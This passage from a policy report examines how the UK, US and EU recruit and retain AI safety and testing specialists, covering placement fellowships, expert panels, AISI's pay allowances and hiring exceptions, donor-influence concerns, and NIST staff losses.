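**A placement fellowship** usually combines a salary paid by an outside organization with training and help finding a host. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs one of the largest for AI. Fellows first do ten weeks of part-time remote training, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, and Horizon helps them find a host in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Horizon says it then funds them for one or two years at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year. A host that takes a fellow for two years therefore avoids paying roughly $156,000 to $380,000 in salary.

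TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in Congress and federal agencies, generally for a year at a time. The legal basis for these placements depends on the host. An agency can use a secondment or a special hiring authority called Schedule A(r). *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2023) gives the AAAS fellowship as an example of Schedule A(r) hiring. Press reports say that the 1970 Act also covers fellows in Congress, although OPM's guidance describes only postings to federal agencies.

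**An expert panel** lets a government get part-time help from people who would not take a full-time job there. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the EU AI Office on general-purpose models. The European Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms, and runs and funds the panel. Members must be independent of AI providers. They help develop ways to test models and advise on which ones pose systemic risks. They can also send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model.

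The independence rule excludes people at frontier AI companies, who know the most about how the newest models behave. University scientists rarely see those models before release. The panel can ask the Commission to request documents, so the panel's advice will depend partly on how willing the Commission is to press companies for them. Canada has a smaller group of about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers.

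A government can **contract an evaluator** under procurement law to do a particular piece of work for a set price and period. In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help assessing risks from general-purpose models. Contracts are a good way to get rare skills, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens, that an agency might need for only a few weeks a year.

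**An on-call reserve** would keep a list of experts who had agreed to help in an emergency. A US bill introduced in 2023, the National Digital Reserve Corps Act, would have had civilians with digital skills work for the government 30 days a year for three years. The US Army did something similar in 2025, when it made several technology executives, including people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, part-time officers in its reserve. A civilian reserve for AI incidents is still only a proposal in the United States. It would have helped officials in June, when they had to assess the reported bypass of Anthropic's safeguards, but only if its members already had security clearances and had practised working together.

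The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has compared the routes systematically.

| Route | Speed | Cost to government | Depth of knowledge | Independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Slow | Full salary, indefinitely | Best knowledge of government; technical skills can age | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Exists |
| Fixed-term post | Medium | Full salary for up to four years | Up-to-date skills, lost when the person leaves | Weaker if the person plans to join a company | Exists |
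| Secondment | Fast | All, some or none of the salary | Deep in one subject | Depends on the home organisation | Exists |
| Placement fellowship | Medium | Little or nothing | Varies; many fellows are new to policy | Open to influence from donors | Exists |
| Expert panel | Slow to set up, then fast | Low | Very deep, but part-time | Strong if members have no company ties | Exists in the EU |
| Evaluator contract | Medium | High per test | Deep but narrow | Weak if AI companies are also clients | Exists; clearinghouse proposed |
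| On-call reserve | Very fast once set up | Low between emergencies | Up-to-date skills, little practice in government | Weak if members keep company jobs | Civilian US version proposed |

All the temporary routes work better when a government already has a few good permanent staff, because someone has to choose the contractor, give the secondee a useful project and remember what the panel said two years ago. A government that starts with only short-term help may get excellent reports but have nobody who can act on them.

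### Why a strong researcher may not fit

Many of the best candidates can't take these jobs. Horizon accepts US citizens and green card holders, which rules out people on student or work visas, and individual government posts can have stricter rules. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some posts require a security clearance, a move to Washington, and a policy or law degree.

Citizenship could become an even bigger obstacle if governments restrict access to the models themselves. The Commerce Department's order in June applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. A British researcher testing Fable 5 for an American nonprofit would presumably have had to stop. Cui and colleagues want agencies to bring in more technically skilled people who live in the United States on temporary visas. This would give agencies many more candidates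 for work that doesn't involve secrets.

Even eligible researchers often lack the knowledge of government that employers want. For example, a researcher may send an excellent 40-page paper on a weakness in a model's safeguards to an agency with no power to act on it. An experienced official would know to send a two-page summary to the committee drafting the relevant bill, early enough to influence the draft.

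The main remedy employers suggested to MATS Research was to place trainees in real policy processes, such as in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. They considered this far more valuable than a policy project done alone. Trainees can learn to form a view on what a rule should say through an independent project, but working in a committee office also shows them who can block the rule and how much of it they would have to give up to get it passed.

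Trainees can start at a think tank, a more forgiving place to learn to write memos, and move into government later. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who planned to begin at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, before moving to the executive branch.

It may sometimes be easier to teach AI to people who already understand government. FAI runs a fellowship on AI policy for mid-career conservatives, including staff from Congress and the administration. They already have relationships that a machine-learning researcher would need years to build. In a few evenings they can learn what to ask the people who test models, though not how to test models themselves. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right, so a programme with conservative credentials may also reach offices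 that would turn away a fellow from San Francisco.

### What Horizon's fellows did next

Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, reports that the organisation has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, is training another 35 in 2026, and has a 100% placement rate. That rate is the share of fellows who found a host for the fellowship, which Horizon itself pays for, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80% that MATS gives for its alumni. Horizon's rate shows that offices want free technical staff and that Horizon is good at matching fellows with hosts.

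Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs after the fellowship. Some joined the State Department and the Department of War. The figure also seems to include jobs at think tanks, so the share who work for a government must be lower, perhaps much lower. Horizon could easily publish separate figures for government and think tank jobs.

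As with MATS, these numbers don't show how many fellows would have gone into policy anyway. Founders Pledge, which appraised Horizon for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. That is encouraging, but the group was small and was speaking to an organisation that advises Horizon's potential donors.

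The case for Horizon may be stronger than the case for a research fellowship that selects equally committed people. Many congressional offices have little money for a technical specialist, so a Horizon fellow often fills a post that would not otherwise exist. Even if the fellow would have found another policy job, the office gets expertise it lacked.

### Do privately funded fellows give donors influence?

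The obvious objection to staff who are free to the government is that whoever pays them may want something in return. The press has raised this concern repeatedly. In December 2022, Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. The following month, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of federal secondments.

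*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised another Politico investigation from later in 2023, which found that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

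In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft and Google were among the companies supporting AAAS and so indirectly paying for researchers who advised Congress on AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes a different complaint about Horizon. Many effective altruists support limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's profiles describe fellows who worked on such limits. Another fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

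In 2023 critics worried that fellows would protect AI companies from regulation, but by the time of the Examiner's article critics accused them of supporting rules that cost chip companies sales. Neither account shows that a donor told a fellow what to do. Banks may well have wanted the bill before the fellow arrived, since many Republican senators take a hard line on China.

Donors can have influence without giving instructions. A senator's AI adviser decides which experts to call, which risks to put at the top of a memo and which amendments sound reasonable. If one donor pays for many such advisers, its choice of programme to fund also affects what kind of person gets the job. A completely honest fellow could still shift an office's priorities towards the donor's.

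Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. By the Examiner's count, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. The most important safeguard is that a member of Congress can ignore a fellow or send them away. All these safeguards work less well in an office where nobody else knows enough about AI to notice slanted advice.

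Horizon also says that its donors span the ideological spectrum, which is hard to check from public records. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, gave 39% of this. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other people's money, so the filings don't show the original donors. Some of the programmes are also linked by funding. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

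Conflict-of-interest law does only a little to limit funders' influence over secondees. Secondees in federal agencies have to follow the same rules as other officials, and can't work on matters in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest. The rules don't cover a foundation that wants stricter AI laws for moral reasons, because it has no financial interest. Publishing the names of each fellow's original donors and host office would be more useful. Cui and colleagues recommend more public reporting on senior secondments, and closer supervision where the duties are more sensitive. Varying the scrutiny in this way is better than treating every fellow alike, because someone who analyses data for an agency can do far less damage than someone who drafts a bill.

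Getting rid of the fellows wouldn't make Congress independent, because offices that lost them would probably rely more on industry briefings. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

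The best answer is for Congress to pay for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress depends on them when it could hire people itself. Zach Graves of FAI estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment might cost about $100 million a year. That is a tiny part of federal spending, but Kosar says voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

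### Officials who come from AI companies, or leave for them

Donor influence is mainly a problem for fellowships, but every route can bring in people who have worked for the companies they will now oversee. One of the fellows in the 2023 investigation had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of a senator who was working on a plan to license AI. Someone in that position may own shares in the company, have close friends there or simply agree with its view of what is reasonable.

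Banning people who have worked for AI companies would be a mistake, because many of those who understand frontier models best have worked for a company that builds them. CAISI has already lost one such expert. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official instead told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining.

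If the Post was right, the reason may have been political. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and his time at OpenAI seems to have caused no trouble. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so he had no obvious tie to a frontier company. He resigned after a few months.

Selling shares resolves the simplest conflict of interest. An official with $1 million of stock in a company could lose a lot of money by reporting that its new model is dangerous. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so the official would have to sell the shares or stay out of that company's tests. Staying out is a poor solution for a small testing centre, because only a few companies build the most capable models and its staff need to be able to test each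 one. Selling can also be difficult if the company is private, so governments should decide how to handle the shares before making a job offer.

Officials who might leave for a company are harder to deal with than those who own its shares, because they may go easy on a future employer without owning any. American law stops officials from handling matters that affect a company while they negotiate a job with it, and restricts how they can lobby their old colleagues afterwards. It generally doesn't stop them from taking the job. A long ban on taking such jobs would protect safety tests better but put off good applicants, particularly researchers who expect to spend only two years in government. It would be more practical to have a second person, with no plans to join the company, review every important result.

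## How did the United Kingdom hire AI specialists?

The United Kingdom built its AI testing team by hiring researchers from AI companies under exceptions to the usual civil service rules, sharing academics with their universities and borrowing staff from nonprofits. In June 2023, the department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience of frontier models. Three years later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff.

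### From one researcher to more than a hundred

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce from the Covid pandemic and gave it similar freedom to act quickly. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

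The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Hogarth tracked progress by the research team's total years of experience in frontier AI, which started at Rajkumar's three. After 11 weeks, Hogarth's team, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported a total of more than 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Seven weeks later, its second progress report gave a total of 150 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). This measure is crude, because a few people with long careers can make a small team look large, but it does show how fast the Taskforce was hiring.

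Early recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment. Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led governance work, and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director in April 2024. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

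The Taskforce also needed people who knew how to get things done in government. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had a reputation for building good teams. His appointment was probably as important as that of any researcher, since somebody had to persuade the rest of the civil service to allow the research hires.

In November 2023, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, lists about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The institute now has £66 million a year.

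In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

### Exceptions to open competition

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, explains how to meet this requirement in documents such as its *Recruitment Principles 2018*. A department typically advertises the job, sifts the applications and interviews a shortlist.

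A civil service hiring competition can take longer than a researcher with several offers is willing to wait. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. A week sounds fast even for an AI company, but a competition lasting months would lose some of the best candidates.

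Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission waive open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when an appointment supports a government employment scheme. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* quotes a draft of the specialist-skills exception, under which a department could appoint someone for up to two years.

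A department normally needs the Civil Service Commission's approval before it makes an exception for a post at Pay Band 2 (roughly director) or above. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) describes two ways to avoid seeking approval for each person separately. A bulk approval covers a group of named people. A class approval covers a kind of job, and the Commission can grant it before the department has found anyone to fill the post.

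AISI and the Commission piloted class approvals from 2024. Suppose AISI wants three people to lead tests of how well models can hack computers. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The department shows the Commission that it needs these people quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government has the skills.
2. The Commission approves the type of job and the selection method, which includes technical and behavioural interviews.
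3. AISI finds a strong candidate at an AI company, interviews her and makes an offer without holding an open competition.
4. AISI reports the appointment, and the Commission checks that it met the conditions.

The Commission started with a small number of posts and raised DSIT's allowance as AISI improved its reporting. This is sensible regulation, because AISI had to show that it could use a small allowance responsibly before it got a larger one. The Commission also publishes all the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above.

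But the published lists cover only senior posts. Most AISI researchers have a base salary well below a director's, so if the Commission judges seniority by base salary, many of them won't be listed. The Commission could fix this by publishing the total number of people AISI has hired under class approvals, without naming the junior ones.

The Commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations, but it didn't name them when it announced this in January 2026. It is also unclear what happened to DSIT's allowance when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

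The Taskforce hired a substantial research team in 2023, before the class approvals pilot began, so class approvals can't explain AISI's early growth. The Taskforce presumably used secondments and other existing exceptions. From the start, it had money, a chair with direct access to the Prime Minister and a November summit that gave everyone a deadline. A government that copied the class approvals without that political support might get much less out of them.

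AISI doesn't use exceptions for every post. The government openly advertised the director's job in June 2026, and the selection process included a take-home task, a session with staff and a panel interview. In August it appointed Henry de Zoete, a technology founder who had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute. If he was chosen through that competition, his appointment shows that an open process can also select a well-connected candidate.

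### The pay device

Civil service pay bands are too low to attract most AI researchers, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance to the base salary. Staff receive the allowance as part of their normal pay. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for researchers who study the behaviour of AI agents, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The pension column below shows the advertised contribution of 28.97% of each base salary.

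| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

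AISI pays pension contributions only on the base. A researcher on £65,000 has a base of £39,850, so the contribution is

£39,850 × 0.2897 = £11,545.

Because only part of the salary counts, the employer's contribution is worth about 18% of this researcher's pay. If the whole salary counted, it would be 29%, or £18,831. The share falls to 15% for someone on £145,000. The pension is still generous, but applicants who see "28.97%" in an advert could easily overestimate it.

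AISI has paid allowances on top of base salaries from the beginning. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported in late 2023 that a team lead could receive a base of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. Advertised salaries at the time ranged from £85,000 to £135,000. The top of the range has since risen by only £10,000, or 7%, which is probably less than inflation. Over the same period, AI companies have competed harder for the same people.

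Companies rarely say what they pay in London. The OpenAI and DeepMind adverts that The Stack looked at offered "competitive" pay without giving a figure. The nearest comparison is a rough estimate by Ryan Kidd of MATS that even a junior software engineer at a frontier company might earn $350,000, which is about £276,000 at the exchange rate of early 2025 and nearly twice AISI's top salary. Kidd's estimate was not specific to London, where pay may well be lower, so the real gap could be smaller. Even so, Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI, as TIME's *Jade Leung* reports.

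The Taskforce wrote in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". AISI also offers things that most universities and nonprofits can't, including access to models before their release, a great deal of computing power and direct contact with ministers.

AISI could afford to pay more. If it had 100 technical staff and paid each of them £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of its annual budget. The rest has to cover other staff, research grants and running costs, but paying a few research leaders much more would add little to total spending. What ministers are willing to defend in public probably limits salaries more than the budget does.

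### Who can apply

For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. This gives it access to many researchers who couldn't take a job in an American agency. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the rules are stricter for policy and operations jobs, which require Commonwealth citizenship, permanent residence, settled status under the EU Settlement Scheme or another qualifying status.

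All recruits must pass a criminal record check and basic identity and employment checks. AISI also strongly prefers technical recruits who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some posts need a higher clearance. The counter-terrorist check and the next level up usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten, which can be a problem for people who have just moved to Britain. An excellent researcher hired from Berkeley could have to wait two years before working on anything classified. Much of AISI's research doesn't need a clearance, so hiring her would still be far better than not being able to.

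Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. This is much closer to how an AI company hires than to the traditional civil service application, where candidates often must fit their answers into a set format.

### What the staff have produced

AISI's researchers tested 16 models in the institute's first year, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. They also released Inspect, testing software that other governments and several AI companies now use. Since then they have published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and measured how far openly available models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The institute has also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams through its Alignment Project.

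Politicians also listen to AISI. On 30 November 2026, it published a letter to the Prime Minister from de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, its chief strategy officer. The same day, Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than people can control it and called for an international agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Without its own researchers, the government would have had to rely on a company or a campaign group for that judgement.

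It is harder to tell whether AISI has made AI models safer. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But AISI often keeps its results and companies' responses private for security and commercial confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the vulnerabilities companies fixed, or whether the companies would have found them without AISI.

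AISI also has no power to stop a release. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds points out that its work didn't prevent Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of Britain's voluntary system, but it is weak evidence about whether AISI hired the right people.

### How long people stay

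AISI doesn't publish staff turnover figures, so the best evidence comes from its leaders, several of whom have left or stepped back after two or three years. Rajkumar left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving became chief scientist and spent about two years at AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he is moving back to California for family reasons and will start an alignment research nonprofit. Leung gave up her full-time roles in September 2026 for personal reasons. She will remain as vice-chair and take a part-time post at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

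AISI has also had three directors in about a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Ilott moved to a more senior job at DSIT in 2025. He now leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. His successor at AISI, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there in August 2026, when de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Brigit Goebelbecker, one of AISI's strategy staff, left after two years to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit.

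Irving, Leung, Ilott, Beaumont and Goebelbecker all moved to nonprofits, a university or other government work, and none joined a frontier AI company. That is encouraging, since one worry is that people will use government jobs as a stepping stone to industry. But five senior people are a poor guide to what other staff will do. Junior engineers have more to gain financially from joining a company, and their moves rarely make the news.

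Others have stayed, including Burnikell, who was in the original Taskforce, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor who has been a research director since at least May 2024. AISI has also replaced some of the expertise it lost, for example by hiring Pawan Mudigonda from Google DeepMind as another research director.

A team of 100 technical staff has to hire about 50 people a year to maintain its size if they stay for two years on average, but only 25 if they stay for four. The two-year limit in the draft exception could increase turnover, because someone hired under it would have to leave or find another legal basis for staying, perhaps just as they had learned how government works. AISI could publish the share of each year's recruits who are still there two years later, which would not identify anyone.

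AISI doesn't publish how many of its staff came through MATS or other AI safety fellowships. Some early recruits came from AI safety nonprofits, and Irving recommends AISI to people early in their careers because they can learn from excellent research leaders there. But AISI can hire only a small fraction of the people that fellowships train. Even if it hired 50 technical staff a year, all of them recent fellows, that would be 2.5% of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026.

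The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to be short mainly of senior people. In his farewell post, Irving appeals for experienced research directors to come and do his job. At least four of the eight entries on AISI's jobs page in October 2026 were general invitations to get in touch rather than specific vacancies. An employer that mainly lacked money or permission to hire would have little reason to advertise like this.

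### Is it fair to other civil servants?

The technical allowance creates large pay gaps between colleagues. A Level 3 researcher earns 63% to 88% more than an official on the same £39,850 base who gets no allowance. At Level 7 the gap is 94%. People who run AISI's operations or turn its findings into advice for ministers may reasonably feel that their work is just as important.

The argument for the allowance is that the researchers could earn much more elsewhere, and that without it most of the jobs would stay empty or go to weaker candidates. That is a good reason to pay more for scarce skills. Experienced heads of operations are also hard to find in AI safety, so AISI should probably be able to offer a few of them an allowance too.

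The lack of open competition is a more serious concern. AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked together or trained on the same programmes. Someone hiring quickly will think of people they already know, and an equally good applicant from outside that circle may never hear about the job. AISI's advertised vacancies and technical tests reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Exceptions had already drawn criticism after the 2024 election, when departments used them to appoint officials with links to the Labour Party. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024) reports that departments made 6,977 appointments by exception in 2023–24, about 7% of all appointments that year. The Commission reviewed the exceptions made in July and August 2024 and was "largely satisfied" with how departments had used them. That review covered departments in general, so it provides little evidence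 about AISI.

The Commission defends the AISI scheme by saying that exceptions are legal, necessary in fields where the civil service struggles to recruit, and closely monitored. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, said that it had helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying the rules with judgement. This is plausible, since several technical interviews are a harder test than many civil servants face. But the Commission helped to design the scheme, so it is not a neutral judge of it. Its defence would be more convincing if it published how many people AISI had hired this way, how many of them AISI already knew, and how their later performance compared with that of people hired through open competitions.

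### Is AISI too close to the companies it tests?

Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The institute tests both companies' models and has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. In its first progress report, the Taskforce promised that appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and that people who left would be subject to the usual rules on jobs outside government. These safeguards apply to any official, and they may be too weak for an organisation whose staff regularly see secret information about a handful of companies, any of which might want to hire them.

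The Commission checks whether AISI chose people properly, but not whether they are independent of the companies they used to work for. AISI could do more about this itself, for example by publishing how many of its staff recently worked for each company and how it keeps them from judging their former colleagues' models.

AISI's dependence on companies for access to their models is probably a bigger threat to its independence than its staff's previous jobs. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials first asked for models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. Officials concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies or risk losing all access. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

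Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid this kind of relationship "in a purely voluntary regime". In November 2024, the government planned to put AISI on a legal footing, but in May 2026 MPs were still asking ministers to reconsider the voluntary approach. A legal right to test models would let AISI's researchers publish a result that embarrasses a company without worrying that it would deny them access to its next model.

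## How have the United States and the European Union fared at hiring and keeping AI specialists?

The US government has run two campaigns to hire technologists since 2023, and between the two it lost many of the technologists it already had. The EU is the only one of the three governments with a standing legal power to test companies' models, but its hiring rules exclude many of the people who could do the testing.

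### Washington's first hiring campaign

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included a "National AI Talent Surge" to bring specialists into federal agencies. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes two special hiring powers that agencies received. Direct hire authority let them fill six kinds of AI job, including computer scientist and data scientist, without rating and ranking the candidates as they normally must. Agencies could also make temporary appointments of up to four years and change the qualifications they asked for.

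Agencies used direct hire for about 30% of their AI job adverts, and the Department of Homeland Security used it to start recruiting 50 technologists. Agencies still advertised these jobs, whereas AISI can sometimes approach a candidate without a competition.

Agencies had plenty of applicants for AI jobs, though many may not have been qualified. Applications in early 2024 were double those in similar periods of the previous two years. According to OPM (2024), an online job fair that October had more than 2,000 registered attendees and a waiting list of about 3,400.

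Hiring slowed after March. The Task Force counted at least 172 hires in the first five months, or about 34 a month. By the end of the first year, OPM had counted just over 250, which implies only about 11 a month after March. The slowdown may partly reflect a difference in counting, since OPM counted "AI practitioners" and the Task Force also counted people in supporting roles.

It is hard to judge whether 250 hires was a good result because the target is unclear. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* describes a goal of 500 total hires by the end of September 2025. The Task Force's table shows a target of more than 500 hires in the last 13 months alone, on top of the earlier ones. The campaign was therefore either halfway to its goal or about a third of the way when Biden left office. Agencies also told the Task Force that they needed over 350 more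 people than they planned to hire.

Few of the 250 may have been able to test a frontier model, because the campaign also covered lawyers, economists, programme managers and recruiters. Agencies reported their own figures. The Defense Department, which the Task Force left out of its total, planned more than 9,000 AI hires by 2025, so it must have been using a very broad definition of AI staff.

### The order's repeal and the cuts of 2025

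President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that his administration kept several structures Biden had used, including a chief AI officer in each major agency. The repeal probably did less damage than the staff cuts that followed.

The cuts were especially risky for new AI staff because federal employees are much easier to dismiss during probation, which typically lasts a year and in some agencies up to three. An administration that wants to shrink the workforce quickly will therefore start with its newest people, whatever their skills. At least a quarter of the AI job listings since 2016 that Brookings found were from 2024 or later, so many of the specialists were still on probation in February 2025. Brookings says it is unclear how many of them the government lost.

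The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI testing centre, seemed likely to suffer badly from staff cuts. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary staff were bracing to be fired, which would leave the US AI Safety Institute "gutted". Lawfare (2025) put the number at risk at 497, about 15% of NIST's staff of roughly 3,400 (Fortune, 2025).

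Two weeks later, NIST fired 73 people. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidise American chip factories, and that none were technical staff. Accounts that rely on the February reports therefore exaggerate what the firings did to AI testing.

But NIST shrank by 17% in 2025, and more than 700 people left, according to personnel data in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 of them took the government's offer of several months' pay in return for resigning, and NIST completed no formal layoffs. Together with the 73 firings, that accounts for about 150 departures. Most of the other 550 or so presumably resigned or retired in the ordinary way, perhaps because they expected worse to come.

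NIST could hardly replace them, because the administration had frozen hiring. At every science agency Zhang examined, new hires made up no more than 2% of the workforce that year.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which writes computing standards and runs its own AI programme alongside the testing centre, lost even more of its staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that about 89 people left, roughly 24% of the staff, and 289 remained. The laboratory also checks that the encryption in products sold to the government meets its standards. The last 30 checks took an average of 348 days. The manager of the checking programme said his team had shortened its backlog since 2020 "in spite of the loss", but would have done much better with the people who had left.

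These figures don't show how many AI safety specialists left NIST. A small testing team could have kept all its members while the rest of the laboratory shrank, or lost half of them without changing the overall percentage much.

Across government, the losses included experienced technologists as well as recent recruits. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes how the administration closed 18F, a team that built digital services for agencies, and turned the White House's technology team into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Thousands of technologists left in this period, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026). By the end of July 2026, Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer,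 was also planning to leave and return to his old company, Palantir.

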